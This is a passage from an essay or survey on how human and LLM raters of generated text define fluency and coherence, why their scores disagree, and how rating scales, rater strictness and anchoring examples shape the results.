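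Belz, Mille and Thomson conclude that no two of the three assess the same criterion. This is clearly right for the second and third. They are less sure about the first, and say in a footnote that they might have classified it differently if they had seen the question raters answered.

Researchers now publish their rating instructions more readily, at least in an appendix, but the instructions still define fluency differently. The human evaluation guidelines of *CoreEval* (2025), a method for rebuilding test questions that models may already have seen in training, define fluent language as free of grammatical and spelling errors. The guidelines of *DEEPAMBIGQA* (2025), a collection of ambiguous questions, define fluency as ease and naturalness, and warn against phrasing that might suggest a machine or a non-native speaker wrote the text. Raters for *The Imperfective Paradox in Large Language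 Models*, which appeared within a few months of *CoreEval*, scored grammar separately from fluency.

*Statistical Multicriteria Evaluation of LLM-Generated Text* equates fluency with grammatical English and instructs raters to ignore stray formatting characters. The RETRO study did not specify whether raters should ignore them.

Definitions written for LLM judges (language models that score texts in place of human raters) vary in the same way. The prompt in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (2025) defines fluency as a natural flow that is easy to follow and does not mention grammar. The one in *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) covers "fluency and grammatical correctness" together, on a scale from 0 to 4, with an example sentence for each point. The example for a score of 3, "The experiment demonstrated positive results, showing success in the implementation", loses a point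 because it lacks the style of a native speaker. Under a definition that requires only grammatical English, the same sentence would not lose a point, and it would probably get full marks on the three-point scale of *CoreEval*. A rater following *DEEPAMBIGQA* might well mark it down for sounding like a machine.

The points on that 0 to 4 scale also concern different qualities. A text gets 0 if it is a word salad with "no coherent meaning", 1 if severe grammatical errors obscure the meaning, and 3 rather than 4 if it has small flaws of style. The judge is told to ignore factual content and relevance, but must still consider meaning to decide whether a text gets 0.

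### What coherence has meant

Belz, Mille and Howcroft consider coherence messier in *Disentangling the Properties of Human Evaluation Methods*, a companion to the survey from the same year. They quote seven definitions, and say they chose the examples in that part of the paper at random, not for their variety.

Several definitions of coherence concern structure or topic. Van de Cruys asked whether a poem was "thematically structured". For Santhanam and Shaikh, who evaluated dialogue systems, a coherent response was one "consistent with the topic of conversation". Chai and Wan generated series of questions and judged whether each was "coherent with previous ones". Yi and colleagues, also working on dialogue, wanted a response that was "comprehensible and relevant to a user's request", which is close to the relevance that RETRO's raters judged.

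The remaining three definitions involve neither structure nor topic. Barros and colleagues used coherence to mean how meaningful a single sentence is, on a scale from 1 (no meaning) to 5 (full meaning). Juraska and colleagues defined the coherence of a conversation as its "grammaticality and fluency". Murray and colleagues wrote that coherence "concerns coherence and readability".

Suppose a visitor asks a museum's chatbot for the opening hours, and it replies either "Museum open at nine, close at five" or "Bananas are a good source of potassium." Raters who take coherence to mean relevance or staying on topic would score the first reply much higher, while raters who take it to mean grammaticality and fluency would strongly prefer the second. Under the definition by Barros and colleagues, the scores should be close because both replies mean something.

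Some of this variety in definitions is harmless, as long as each paper prints its definition and nobody compares the scores across tasks. A poem, a series of questions and a conversation are coherent in different ways, and a researcher who adapts the definition to the task is following Wallach and colleagues' recommendation to make the concept explicit before rating starts. Thematic structure, good ordering and fit with earlier turns can all be specific forms of coherence, but grammaticality cannot, so reporting it as coherence misleads readers.

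The definitions also depend on one another. Mahapatra and colleagues explain readability as fluency, while Zang and Wan explain it as fluency and coherence. For Murray and colleagues coherence involves readability, and for Juraska and colleagues it involves fluency. Taken together, these definitions are circular. Papers also use different names for nearly the same quality. What Juraska and colleagues call coherence is almost exactly what Chen and colleagues call "language naturalness", which means that text is grammatically correct and fluent, whether or not it is true.

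Newer rating instructions are longer but no more alike. *CoreEval* defines coherence as whether a single question is logically clear and explicit, and raters lower the score if the wording is vague or not direct enough. Many researchers would call that clarity. *Statistical Multicriteria Evaluation of LLM-Generated Text* tells raters to look out for a "collection of jumbled topics", which a single short question could not be.

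### Why these two words are so easy to stretch

The words themselves are part of the explanation, and carelessness may be another part. To compare evaluations, Belz, Mille and Howcroft separate what raters judge from how they judge it, and use three properties to describe what is judged.

Quality criteria can be classified by three properties, each with three options, which gives 27 possible kinds of criterion. The first property is the type of quality. For a correctness criterion, one can say in general when a text is as good as it can be. For example, a text is fully grammatical when it contains no grammatical errors. For a goodness criterion, one can only say which of two texts is better. Feature criteria cover traits, such as being funny or conversational, that are desirable in some settings and unwelcome in others. The second property is the aspect of the text being judged, which can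 be its form, its content, or both. The third is the frame of reference. Raters may judge a text in its own right, against the input the system received, or against something external, such as a knowledge base or the facts of the world.

Fluency is a goodness criterion, which means it has no clear maximum. Even a text without a single disfluency could perhaps be more fluent with a better word or a different sentence structure. (A reviewer pointed out that less fluency may be better in expressionist poetry, which would make fluency a feature.) But whoever designs a rating scale has to define its top point. The obvious solution is to borrow the maximum from a related criterion that has one, which may be why so many definitions of fluency mention grammar. The ARPA raters gave a five to a perfectly formed English sentence, the Linguistic Data Consortium's scale ends at "Flawless English", and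 the top of the *CoreEval* scale requires correct grammar and spelling. Another option is to use human writing as the standard. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* gives its best score to text "indistinguishable from high-quality human writing". Both standards give raters something definite to check, but neither is quite the same as fluency.

Defining a criterion without naming related criteria can make the definition circular. Belz, Mille and Thomson propose a taxonomy of standard criteria to remedy the confusion over what criteria mean. They avoid using the name of one criterion to define another, and so they define fluency by saying that a better system produces more fluent output.

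For coherence the trouble lies in the other two properties. In the 2020 classification it belongs to the text as a whole, and a fault in either form or meaning can lower it, so a researcher can concentrate on one and neglect the other. The word also invites the question "coherent with what?". Four of the evaluations that Belz, Mille and Howcroft classify differ in these respects:

| Who evaluated "coherence" | What the score was about | Type of quality | Aspect | Judged against |
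|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van de Cruys | Thematic structure of a poem | Goodness | Content | Nothing outside the poem |
| Chai and Wan | Fit of a question with earlier ones | Goodness | Content | The earlier questions |
| Barros and colleagues | Whether a sentence means anything | Correctness | Content | Nothing outside the sentence |
| Juraska and colleagues | Grammar and fluency of a conversation | Correctness and goodness | Form | Nothing outside the conversation |

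The RETRO score would add another row, for content judged against the input.

A classification like this is useful to someone planning an evaluation because it replaces a vague word with three questions that have short answers. It is less stable as a description of what coherence and fluency are. In 2020 coherence concerned form and content together, but in the 2025 taxonomy, which has two of the same three authors, it concerns only content. Yu and colleagues' undefined "fluency" was a quality of form in the earlier scheme, but in 2025 it belongs to a category that covers the text as a whole. Pan and colleagues' "grammar and correct logic" counted as three aspects of quality in 2020 and as two in 2025, and the 2025 paper calls the second of them coherence on one page and logicality on another. People who have spent years on these distinctions still move the boundaries, so it is hard to expect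 crowd workers to find them without help.

### Cohesion and coherence

Linguists' distinction between cohesion and coherence would clear up some of the confusion. Cohesion is the set of visible links between the sentences of a text, such as pronouns that point back to something, or words like "also" and "then". Coherence is what makes the text a sensible whole. The classic account of cohesion is Halliday and Hasan's, from 1976. *Rubrik's Cube* (2025), which sets out criteria for judging explanations, quotes their definition but rejects it as far too theoretical for most people. It uses a plainer one from research on writing, which defines cohesion as explicit cues that let a reader connect the ideas.

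Stefanowitsch (2020), in *Text linguistics*, shows the difference between cohesion and coherence with an encyclopedia entry about apple corers. One version removes the pronouns and linking words and rewrites each sentence so that it could stand alone. It is clumsy and repetitive but still coherent. Another version keeps all the linking devices but fills the gaps between them with phrases from unrelated texts, so that the definition of an apple corer is followed by "It may also be used to determine the need for heart surgery". The "it" and "also" still link the sentences grammatically, so the passage is cohesive, but it makes no sense.

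In a third version, Stefanowitsch shuffles the first five clauses of the entry. Every clause is still about apple corers and no information is missing, but the text describes the device's parts before explaining what it is for, and it is no longer coherent. If the prompt were "apple corer", raters who judged coherence by relevance to the prompt, as in the RETRO study, would have no reason to lower the score.

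Some linguists consider the distinction unnecessary. Stefanowitsch reports their view and grants that the two nearly always occur together in natural language, because people who have a connected thought tend to use connecting words. It may therefore matter little which of the two a rater judges in human writing. That assumption is riskier for machine-written text. Stefanowitsch observes of the nonsense passage that linking words prompt readers to search for a connection. A model that places "therefore" and "however" fluently could thus get credit for an argument that isn't there.

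How cohesion and coherence are related is in dispute. Reinhart (1980) proposed that a coherent text must be cohesive, consistent and relevant, where consistent means that each sentence fits logically with those before it. *CoheSentia* (2023) uses this proposal to collect coherence scores for machine-written stories. *A Novel Computational and Modeling Foundation for Automatic Coherence Assessment* (2023) also adopts it, and gives the example of a passage that has proper pronouns and connecting words but in which a dead person makes a decision, so it is cohesive but not consistent. Stefanowitsch's stripped-down apple corer text, described as coherent with no cohesive devices, conflicts with Reinhart's proposal mostly in terminology. The text repeats "apple corer" in sentence after sentence, and Reinhart counts a reference to the same thing as a link.

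A deeper objection is that readers presuppose coherence and use that assumption to identify the links between sentences, instead of inferring coherence from the links. Halliday and Hasan's example is a recipe that tells the cook to wash and core six cooking apples and then put "them" into a dish. They held that the link between "them" and the apples joins the sentences into a text. Morgan argued in *Toward a Rational Model of Discourse Comprehension* that readers can't tell from the word "them" alone that it means the apples and not, say, the writer's uncles. They settle on the apples because they already assume that the recipe makes sense.

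Carrell (1982) concluded in *Cohesion Is Not Coherence* that features of a text cannot account for its coherence, however they are arranged, because such an account leaves out what the reader contributes. According to Sanders, Hoek and Scholman in *Experimental Studies in Discourse*, the dominant view in the study of discourse is now that connectedness belongs to the reader's mental representation of a text, not to the text itself. Their example is "James fired the guy from the accounting department. He was embezzling money." There is no "because", and "he" could be James, but readers understand at once that the guy from accounting took the money and was fired for it, since they know how offices work.

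In *Cohesion and coherence*, Bublitz (2010) draws a distinction that bears directly on ratings. Cohesion stays the same whoever reads the text, but coherence varies with the reader's interpretation. Linguists have mostly given up looking for a single canonical definition of coherence, and Bublitz writes that the two terms "still mean different things to different people" even among specialists.

If that is right, a program could in principle count cohesion, but researchers would have to ask people about coherence. The classical model, which assumes one true score per text, then needs a qualification, because the true score depends on who is reading. A summary of a tax ruling may be coherent to an accountant and seem like a series of unrelated statements to a crowd worker, without either being mistaken. A definition of coherence for raters would have to specify the intended reader, as well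 as the aspect of the text to rate and what to compare it with. None of the definitions of coherence quoted above specifies an intended reader.

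## How raters given the same question read it differently

Even when raters answer the same question, each has to decide what it means. In *Can Large Language Models Be an Alternative to Human Evaluation?*, Chiang and Lee (2023) asked some raters how they had decided. They hired three certified English teachers to rate 400 story fragments, half written by Reddit users and half by GPT-2, a language model from 2019. One question was "How well do the sentences in the story fragment fit together?", with answers from 1 to 5 and no further definition.

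The teachers said they looked for sentences in a logical sequence and asked themselves whether the story made sense, which is a judgement of coherence. Taken literally, the question is about the links between sentences, which is closer to cohesion. When rating grammar, most of the teachers checked punctuation, but one told Chiang and Lee that punctuation isn't part of grammar. That teacher could therefore give a 5 to a story with well-built sentences and missing commas, while an equally careful colleague gave it a 3.

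The raters gave these answers from memory after six to ten hours of rating, and people explaining a habit may describe a tidier rule than the one they followed. Two methods from questionnaire research partly avoid this problem. In a think-aloud study, raters say what they are thinking while they choose a number. In a cognitive interview, the researcher asks right after an answer how the rater understood the question's wording. Chiang and Lee used neither, so their interviews show that careful raters can hold different standards, but not how often a standard determined a score.

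The people who write the forms don't always agree on the terms either. Zhou, Daumé and colleagues (2022), in *Deconstructing NLG Evaluation*, interviewed 18 people who build or evaluate text generation systems and then surveyed 61. Of those surveyed, 47 per cent counted coherence among their most important criteria and 44 per cent fluency. One interviewee said that linguists clearly distinguish fluency from grammaticality but most people in the field don't know the distinction. Another said that many of the terms overlap, especially for someone who rates texts by hand. Zhou and colleagues recruited mostly researchers, through their own contacts and social media, so the percentages are rough, and they spoke to people who run evaluations, not to raters. But a researcher who doesn't separate fluency from grammaticality is unlikely to write instructions that help raters do so.

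### What each rater has to decide

One decision is how much text to judge at a time. Suppose the question is about fluency and the text is:

> The ferry leaves at noon. Otters sleep holding hands. My brother prefers the blue one.

A rater who goes sentence by sentence finds nothing wrong and gives a 5. A rater who reads the three sentences as one passage finds that it lurches from subject to subject, and gives a 2. Coherence ratings have a similar problem:

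> Anna bought a dog. The dog bit a postman. Postmen wear uniforms. Uniforms are often blue.

Each sentence in the passage about Anna picks up a word from the one before, so a rater who checks neighbouring sentences would score it high, but a rater who expects the passage to have a point would not. Researchers can decide in advance which reading raters should use. *Evaluating Creative Language Generation* (Potash, Romanov and Rumshisky, 2016) defined coherence in computer-generated rap lyrics as how well a line matches the preceding one, and collected scores line by line because that is easier than judging a whole verse. The passage about Anna would do well under that definition, but Chiang and Lee's teachers, who looked at the whole story, would probably have marked it down.

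Raters may also judge the same text by different standards. "The meeting of tomorrow is cancelled because of the illness of the director" breaks no rule of grammar, so a rater who counts mistakes would give it a 5. A native speaker would more likely write "tomorrow's meeting" and "because the director is ill", so a rater who uses native speakers as the standard might give it a 3, and one who compares it with good prose might go lower still. The instructions for crowd workers in *Locally Typical Sampling* (2022) combine two of these standards. They require grammatical English that sounds natural and reserve the top grade for sentences that have at most one error and read as if a native speaker wrote them. The instructions in *Statistical Multicriteria Evaluation of LLM-Generated Text* remove the conflict by counting any grammatical English as natural. But they also define overall quality partly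 by how human-like a text seems, which gives raters a new reason to mark the stiff sentence down.

For coherence, a rater has to decide whether truth matters:

> Whales are the largest fish in the sea. They breathe through gills, so they never need to come up for air.

The passage stays on its subject, and its "so" introduces a sensible conclusion. A rater who considers only how well the sentences fit together could give it a 5, and a rater who is reluctant to call false statements coherent could give it a 2. The instructions in *Statistical Multicriteria Evaluation of LLM-Generated Text* support both readings. They define coherence without mentioning truth, but the raters gave a single score for quality, and the scale descriptions require accurate content for a 5 and allow "mostly accurate" content for a 3.

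Asking separate questions can help. Agrahari, Kumar and Singh (2026), in *TRIDENT and SHAKTI*, had raters score Hindi texts for factuality as well as coherence, so a rater who objects to the claim about gills can lower the factuality score instead of the coherence score. Their factuality scale also penalises irrelevant claims, so it covers relevance, which the RETRO study treated as part of coherence. Chiang and Lee instead kept relevance out of the other scores by showing the prompt only after the questions on grammar, fit and enjoyment. A teacher reading a neat story about a bakery would have scored how well the sentences fit together before learning that the prompt asked for a story about a lighthouse. Only one teacher reportedly changed earlier scores after seeing the prompt, and for only one story.

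Some features look like faults to one rater and irrelevant to another:

> The dog is big. It is black. It lives in the gard

A rater may take off points for the childish sentences, for the missing end, for both or for neither. The instructions in *Statistical Multicriteria Evaluation of LLM-Generated Text* rule out both deductions. Raters are to accept simple English and to ignore an incomplete final word or sentence, stray formatting characters and spaces inside words, as in "don 't". Such rules are needed only if someone expects raters to count these things. The raters in this study were two of its authors, who had little need for the rules, and *Locally Typical Sampling* has very similar ones on simple English and split words, so the list probably reflects earlier experience with crowd workers.

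Without a rule for scoring texts that are cut off, a minor habit among raters can shift a comparison. Suppose a length limit cuts off half of one model's texts and none of another's, and a third of the raters deduct one point from each text that is cut off. The first model's average rating then falls by about 0.17 points, which is about fifteen times the difference in coherence between RETRO and the model it was compared with.

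None of these rules mentions dialect. "The car needs washed, but I might could do it Saturday" follows patterns that many speakers in Appalachia use, so one rater may see nothing wrong with it while another counts two mistakes. Zhou and colleagues warn that defining grammaticality by the rules of mainstream US English excludes varieties such as Appalachian English and African American Language, along with their speakers, and that conflating grammaticality with fluency makes the exclusion worse. In their survey, 52 per cent agreed that generated text should follow the standard grammar of its language. Only 30 per cent of those who used crowdsourcing always or often had demographic information about their raters, so most could not have checked whether raters from different regions scored such sentences differently.

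The remaining decision arises when one question names several criteria, as fifty of the questions in the survey by Howcroft and colleagues did. Suppose a rater asked for "fluency and coherence" combines a grammar score g and a sense score c into a single number:

s = w·g + (1 − w)·c

where w is the weight that the rater gives to grammar. "Gravity won the mayoral election, so the soup has excellent handwriting" has g = 5 and c = 1. With w = 0.75 it gets a 4, and with w = 0.25 it gets a 2. "Train late today because snow it fall on track" has roughly g = 1 and c = 5, and the same two raters give it a 2 and a 4. They put the two texts in opposite orders although they agree completely about the grammar and the sense of each. A third rater might let the worst fault decide and give both texts a 1.

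Gaps this large occur in real scores. In another task, Chiang and Lee asked three English teachers to rate how "natural and fluent" news titles were. Programs had replaced some of the words with near-synonyms to fool a classifier, so that in one title "expand its phone service" became "further its phone deployment". The teachers' average scores were 3.36, 1.80 and 1.36 for one program's titles, and 4.2, 2.96 and 1.88 for another's. The altered phrase breaks no rule of grammar, but hardly any journalist would write it, so a teacher who gives grammar more weight than naturalness would score it higher. The teachers may also have read the question the same way but used the numbers differently. All three rated the second program's titles highest on average, which fits either explanation.

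Good instructions don't entirely prevent raters from disagreeing. In *Statistical Multicriteria Evaluation of LLM-Generated Text*, the two raters scored 300 texts for quality, defined as how human-like, fluent and coherent a text seemed. They were colleagues on the paper and had written definitions and a description of every scale point, but they agreed only moderately on which texts were better. The rank correlation between their scores was 0.518. Their weighted kappa, which treats a two-point difference as worse than a one-point difference, was 0.324.

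### Agreement on fluency and agreement on coherence

Raters should agree less on coherence than on fluency if coherence leaves more for them to decide, and an early study found that they did. Potash and colleagues had two raters grade each line of rap lyrics as strongly, weakly or not fluent, and likewise for coherence. The raters chose the same grade for 67 per cent of lines on fluency and 43 per cent on coherence. Potash and colleagues attribute the gap to coherence depending on meaning, which makes it more subjective, while fluency depends more on syntax.

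Those figures include matches that happen by chance, and a rough correction makes the contrast starker. Potash and colleagues counted the grades as 1, 0.5 and 0, and the average coherence score was 0.713. Of all the ways to divide lines among the grades that give this average, the one with the fewest chance matches has 54.6 per cent strongly coherent, 33.3 per cent weakly coherent and 12 per cent not coherent. Two people who handed out grades at random in these proportions would agree on this share of lines:

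0.546² + 0.333² + 0.120² ≈ 0.42

The observed agreement on coherence was 0.43. For fluency, the same calculation gives an agreement of 0.43 by chance, and the observed figure was 0.67. The calculation is approximate because it assumes that the two raters used the grades in similar proportions and because the published averages are taken over artists, not lines. Even so, the study offers almost no evidence that its raters agreed about coherence more than they would by chance.

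The definitions may have contributed. Raters had to judge how believable it was that one line would follow another in a rap verse, which depends on how much rap they know. Potash and colleagues also ruled that a repeated line was not coherent, since their model tended to repeat itself, but a rater who thinks of a chorus might find that rule hard to apply. The fluency scale also involved meaning, because its lowest grade was for "highly incoherent text".

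Ten years later, Agrahari and colleagues found the same gap in Hindi. They had four native speakers rate 800 texts. Two were graduate students in computer science and two specialised in Hindi linguistics.

| What they rated | Choices | Krippendorff's alpha | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluency | 3 | 0.769 | 0.719 |
| Human-like or machine-like | 2 | 0.671 | 0.543 |
| Coherence | 2 | 0.535 | 0.456 |

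Raters agreed more about fluency than about coherence, but the two figures are not quite comparable because fluency had three grades and coherence only two. The middle row, on whether a machine had written the text, is a better match for coherence because it also offered two choices. Oddly, raters agreed more on that question than on whether the text was coherent.

The choice of texts may partly explain the low coefficients. The researchers had dropped generator settings that kept producing bad output, so incoherent texts were probably rare, and chance-corrected coefficients fall when nearly all texts deserve the same label. If two raters each call 90 per cent of texts coherent and match on 90 per cent of them, kappa is only (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.44, because they would match on 82 per cent by chance. With two labels and four ratings for each of 800 texts, alpha and kappa should be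 almost identical, so the gap between 0.535 and 0.456 suggests missing ratings or some difference in the calculation. Agreement is higher for fluency than for coherence on both coefficients.

This pattern does not always hold. When the teachers in Chiang and Lee's study rated the human-written stories, alpha was 0.33 for grammar and 0.32 for how well the sentences fit together. For the GPT-2 stories, it was 0.10 and 0.14. Careful raters of English stories thus agreed about equally poorly on the two qualities. Grammar is only part of fluency, but it should be the easiest part to agree on.

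### Crowd workers and English teachers

Low agreement can also come from raters who barely read the text. Karpinska, Akoury and Iyyer (2021) asked crowd workers and English teachers the same questions in *The Perils of Using Mechanical Turk to Evaluate Open-Ended Text Generation*. They first surveyed 45 papers that had used Mechanical Turk. Of the 24 that used a five-point scale, 19 had labelled only its two ends, so Karpinska and colleagues did the same. Chiang and Lee later reused the study's coherence question, the one about sentences fitting together.

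Three crowd workers scored each of 200 human-written stories and 200 GPT-2 stories. The workers had good records on the platform and lived in English-speaking countries. The researchers ran the human-story task on three different days, with new workers each time. Three teachers also rated all 400 stories. They rated the human ones first and the GPT-2 ones a week later, without being told that a machine had written the second set.

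| Raters | Coherence, human stories | Coherence, GPT-2 stories | Alpha, human stories | Alpha, GPT-2 stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers | 4.11, 3.92 and 4.05 on three days | 3.82 | 0.14, −0.03 and 0.13 | 0.05 |
| Teachers | 4.38 | 3.73 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

The teachers rated the human stories 0.65 points higher, while the workers rated them 0.10 to 0.29 points higher, depending on the day. But the teachers agreed with one another on the human stories no more than the first day's workers did, with an alpha of 0.14 in both groups.

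Many workers were careless. Karpinska and colleagues measured the time between submissions, because the platform's timer keeps running while a worker has several tasks open. One worker with a reported average of 360 seconds per story actually averaged 22 seconds, with a median of 13. Across the experiments, about 42 per cent of the ratings came from workers whose median time was under 40 seconds. When the researchers dropped those workers from the second day's data, the average coherence score for human stories rose from 3.92 to 4.33, close to the teachers' 4.38. The average relevance score rose only from 3.71 to 3.74.

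The hurried workers may have been judging the stories by their form rather than answering at random. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022), a survey of evaluation problems, cites a finding that Mechanical Turk raters tend to judge a text's form more than its content. The GPT-2 stories had good grammar (the teachers gave them 4.56 for it, against 4.50 for the human ones), so a worker who skimmed them for form would have found little wrong with their coherence. If so, haste adds a systematic error rather than a random one.

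In interviews afterwards, all three teachers said that coherence was easy to rate in the human stories but the hardest quality to rate in the GPT-2 ones. They had tried to work out what the author might have meant by the strange passages. Their average time per story rose from about 70 to 87 seconds, while the workers' fell from 135 to 92.

### A different reading, a different taste, or carelessness

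Two raters can give the same text a 2 and a 4 because they understood the question differently, because they understood it the same way but have different tastes, or because one of them wasn't paying attention. Harvey and colleagues distinguish these causes as ambiguity, subjectivity and error. Ambiguity and error need fixing, but subjectivity may not, because readers do differ in taste.

The comments that Chiang and Lee's teachers made on individual stories show the difference. One teacher justified a low grammar score for a GPT-2 story by citing the sentence "A man I once was won't be able to marry me", which doesn't make sense. Its grammar is arguably fine, so this teacher was reading "grammatically correct" to include meaning. Another story, by a human writer, describes what a sniper sees through the windows of a hotel. One teacher agreed with a low score for how well the sentences fit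 together, because the story "was jumpy". A colleague disagreed, because the sniper's gaze moves from room to room and the text follows it. Both teachers noticed the jumps and took the question to be about connections between sentences, but they disagreed about whether the point of view excused the jumps.

In *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, Clark, August and colleagues (2021) found a similar split when they asked people whether a person or a machine had written a story. Raters sometimes cited the same aspect of a text as evidence for opposite conclusions.

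To find out why raters had disagreed, Karpinska and colleagues had two of the teachers discuss 60 stories on which their scores for grammar, coherence or relevance had differed most. The teachers first rated the stories again without seeing their old scores. In about 20 per cent of cases, one of them disagreed with their own earlier rating and attributed it to a lapse. Another common cause was missing world knowledge, since a reference that one teacher recognised could look like a non sequitur to the other. Some stories also used slang that broke the official rules but suited the prompt, and one teacher rated their grammar high while the other rated it low. After discussion, the teachers reached a consensus on 80 per cent of the stories. Karpinska and colleagues attributed the remaining disagreements to differences in strictness.

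The exercise shows that all three causes occur even among careful, qualified raters, but we can infer little about ordinary ratings from the proportions. The researchers chose the stories with the largest disagreements, which will include more than the usual share of slips, and two people can't represent raters in general. The teachers' consensus is also hard to interpret, because one may have persuaded the other to read the question as allowing slang, or may simply have been more insistent.

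No single check separates the causes, but several together can:

| Check | A different reading | The same reading, a different taste | Carelessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same rater scores the text again later | Much the same score | Much the same score | Often a different score |
| The rater explains the score | Mentions an aspect that others left out | Mentions the same aspect and judges it differently | Gives a reason that doesn't fit the text |
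| Researchers spell out what counts | Scores move closer together | Scores stay apart | Little change |
| Researchers change one aspect of the text | Scores move for some raters only | Scores move for all, by different amounts | Scores don't follow the change |

A worker who clicks 4 for every text will pass the first check, so researchers also need reading times or a text with an obvious fault. The table has no clear place for differences in knowledge, because a rater who misses an allusion may still have understood the question and read carefully. Strictness can look like a difference in taste in every row, although strict raters may differ from others only in what they take a number to mean.

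Researchers also have to decide whose reading counts. Karpinska and colleagues recommend expert raters whenever possible. But van der Lee, Gatt and colleagues (2019) write in *Best practices for the human evaluation of automatically generated text* that experts bring their own opinions and biases, and that their judgements predict those of general readers only to a limited extent. They add that low agreement can be informative if the aim is to find problems in a text, because different raters notice different things. In ratings of overall quality, however, they consider it a reason not to generalise to a wider population. The teachers rated human and GPT-2 stories further apart than the workers did, which suggests that they read more carefully but doesn't show that they understand coherence the way ordinary readers do.

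The last check in the table works for either group and needs no interviews. Researchers could rewrite the passage about whales so that whales are mammals that breathe air and therefore have to surface, keeping the same number of sentences and the same connecting words. They would show each rater one version, then the other some weeks later, with enough other texts mixed in to keep the rater from noticing the pair. A rater who gives the accurate version a higher coherence score, when only the facts differ, is counting truth as part of coherence.

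## How the numeric scale shapes the answer

Two raters can agree on what fluency means, notice the same faults and still choose different numbers. If a review is missing one "the", one rater may give it a 4 because it contains a mistake, and another a 5 because the mistake doesn't make it harder to read. Differences of this size are common. In *Large Language Models can impersonate politicians and other public figures* (2024), a representative sample of the British public rated several qualities, including coherence, on five-point scales. Agreement was modest, but two people who rated the coherence of the same item usually chose numbers on the same side of the scale, one point apart.

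Averaging shrinks random differences in ratings, but not those that come from the wording of the scale and raters' habits, which stay the same from text to text.

### Two fluency scales, point by point

He, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *AnnoLLM*, had ChatGPT write conversations for a dataset on which researchers can train and test search systems. Three raters then read 100 of the conversations and scored how fluent they were. The scale had these points:

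| Score | Can the conversation be understood? | Language |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | No segment is fluent |
| 2 | No | Some segments are fluent |
| 3 | To some extent | Many grammatical errors |
| 4 | Yes | Several grammatical errors |
| 5 | Not mentioned | Extremely fluent, no grammatical errors |

The lower points on the scale depend on whether the conversation makes sense, and the upper points on its grammar. This works as long as problems with sense and grammar occur together. But suppose someone asks when the library closes and gets the reply "The library closes its colours into seven quiet spoons." Nobody can understand the conversation, which rules out 3 and 4. A 1 is wrong because the language is fluent, and a 2 fits badly because all of it is fluent, not just some segments. The conversation contains no grammatical errors, so it arguably meets the description of a 5. A careful rater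 could defend a 2 or a 5, depending on whether fluency includes making sense, which the scale should have specified.

The scale has a smaller gap near the top. The stiff sentence about "the meeting of tomorrow" has no errors, so it can't be a 4, but few people would call it extremely fluent. Most raters would presumably give it a 5 because no other score fits better.

Liu, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluate What You Can't Evaluate*, tested how well language models judge dialogue replies. They described ten levels for each of four qualities (fluency, coherence, relevance and consistency). Three graduate students rated the replies using the same descriptions, and the researchers compared the models' scores with the students'.

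Coherence has its own ten-level scale, which concerns how a reply connects with the conversation before it, but the fluency scale also mentions coherence. Level 1 of fluency includes "poor coherence", level 6 requires coherent expression, and level 7 requires expression that is "fluent and coherent". Levels 8 to 10 don't mention coherence. A rater who reads the descriptions literally therefore couldn't give a 6 or 7 to a reply in flawless English that doesn't hang together, but could give it a 10. A rater who assumes that the requirements of level 7 also apply to higher levels would score it much lower, and the reply would then lose marks for the same fault on both scales.

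The ten-level scale also looks more precise than its descriptions are. Levels 2 and 3 both have many grammatical errors, and levels 4 and 5 both have some, though level 4 is "acceptable" and level 5 is "generally clear". Level 7 allows "only a few minor errors", level 8 "some minor errors" and level 9 "few errors", so a rater who counts mistakes might find that level 8 allows more of them than level 7. The students still agreed well, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.766. They all worked in language technology and may have shared a sense of how good a reply was, which let them score replies without relying much on the descriptions.

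### Strict raters, cautious raters and fixed examples

The middle of a scale can mean different things. *The Next Chapter* (Xie, Cohn and Lau, 2023) compared stories by GPT-3 with stories by older systems and by people. Its raters were to give a story a 3 for fluency if it had a few grammar errors that didn't do much to hinder understanding. On the scale used by He and colleagues, a text that readers can understand despite several grammatical errors gets a 4. Raters who have worked with one scale may apply its standards to another, and raters who get no descriptions of the scores have to decide for themselves whether a 3 means average, acceptable or slightly disappointing.

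When Xie and colleagues examined why their crowd workers disagreed about fluency, they found that the workers had very different standards, and some were much stricter about grammar than others. They also had university volunteers, nearly all PhD students, rate a second set of stories. The volunteers generally gave somewhat higher scores, which the researchers attribute to greater tolerance among people who had seen more machine-written text.

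Strictness does little harm if every rater scores texts from every model, because it lowers all the models' scores equally. If different people rate different models, the gap between the models' scores includes the difference between the people. Differences in how much of the scale raters use are harder to deal with. Suppose one rater prefers model A but avoids the ends of the scale, giving A a 4 and B a 2. Another prefers B and gives it a 5, and gives A a 1. Each model has one supporter, but A averages 2.5 and B averages 3.5, because the second rater uses more of the scale and so has more influence.

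A common correction converts each rater's scores to z-scores by subtracting that rater's mean and dividing by that rater's standard deviation. Both raters' scores then become plus one and minus one, and the models tie. But this correction assumes that raters' averages differ only because raters use the scale differently. If one rater happened to get mostly bad texts, the correction will raise the scores of those texts.

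In 2004, Gary King and colleagues proposed a better way to separate habit from judgement in surveys that compare countries. Respondents rate themselves and also rate the same short descriptions of imaginary people, called anchoring vignettes. When asked how much say they had in their government, respondents in China rated their own say higher than respondents in Mexico did, which is surprising given the two political systems. The order of the two countries reversed when the researchers measured these answers against the same respondents' ratings of imaginary people with more or less influence.

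The method would also work for fluency if all raters scored the same two fixed texts, one clumsy and one smooth, along with the new ones. Suppose a strict rater gives the clumsy text a 2, the smooth one a 4 and a new text a 3, while a generous rater gives them a 3, a 5 and a 4. Their scores for the new text differ, but both place it between the fixed texts. Researchers can replace the score with one of five positions: below the clumsy text, level with it, between the two, level with the smooth text, or above the smooth text. With J fixed texts there are 2J + 1 positions.

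King and colleagues' method assumes that each person uses the scale in the same way for the fixed examples as for everything else, and that everyone sees the same level of the quality in each example. The second assumption is doubtful for a word like fluency. If one of the fixed examples were the reply about the library and the spoons, a rater who cares only about grammar would put it near the top and a rater who expects sense would put it near the bottom, and no adjustment could make their ratings comparable. Researchers could still detect the problem, because raters who differ only in strictness put the fixed examples in the same order. If the order differs, the raters probably disagree about what to judge.

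Xie and colleagues came close to this design. To screen crowd workers, they mixed in a human-written story and one produced by a simple program that picks each word based on the previous two. Workers had to score the human story 3.5 or higher and the other 2.0 or lower, and only ten of 100 passed. Each batch of the main task also included two control stories. Xie and colleagues used these stories to filter and monitor workers, but the scores could also have shown how strict each remaining worker was.

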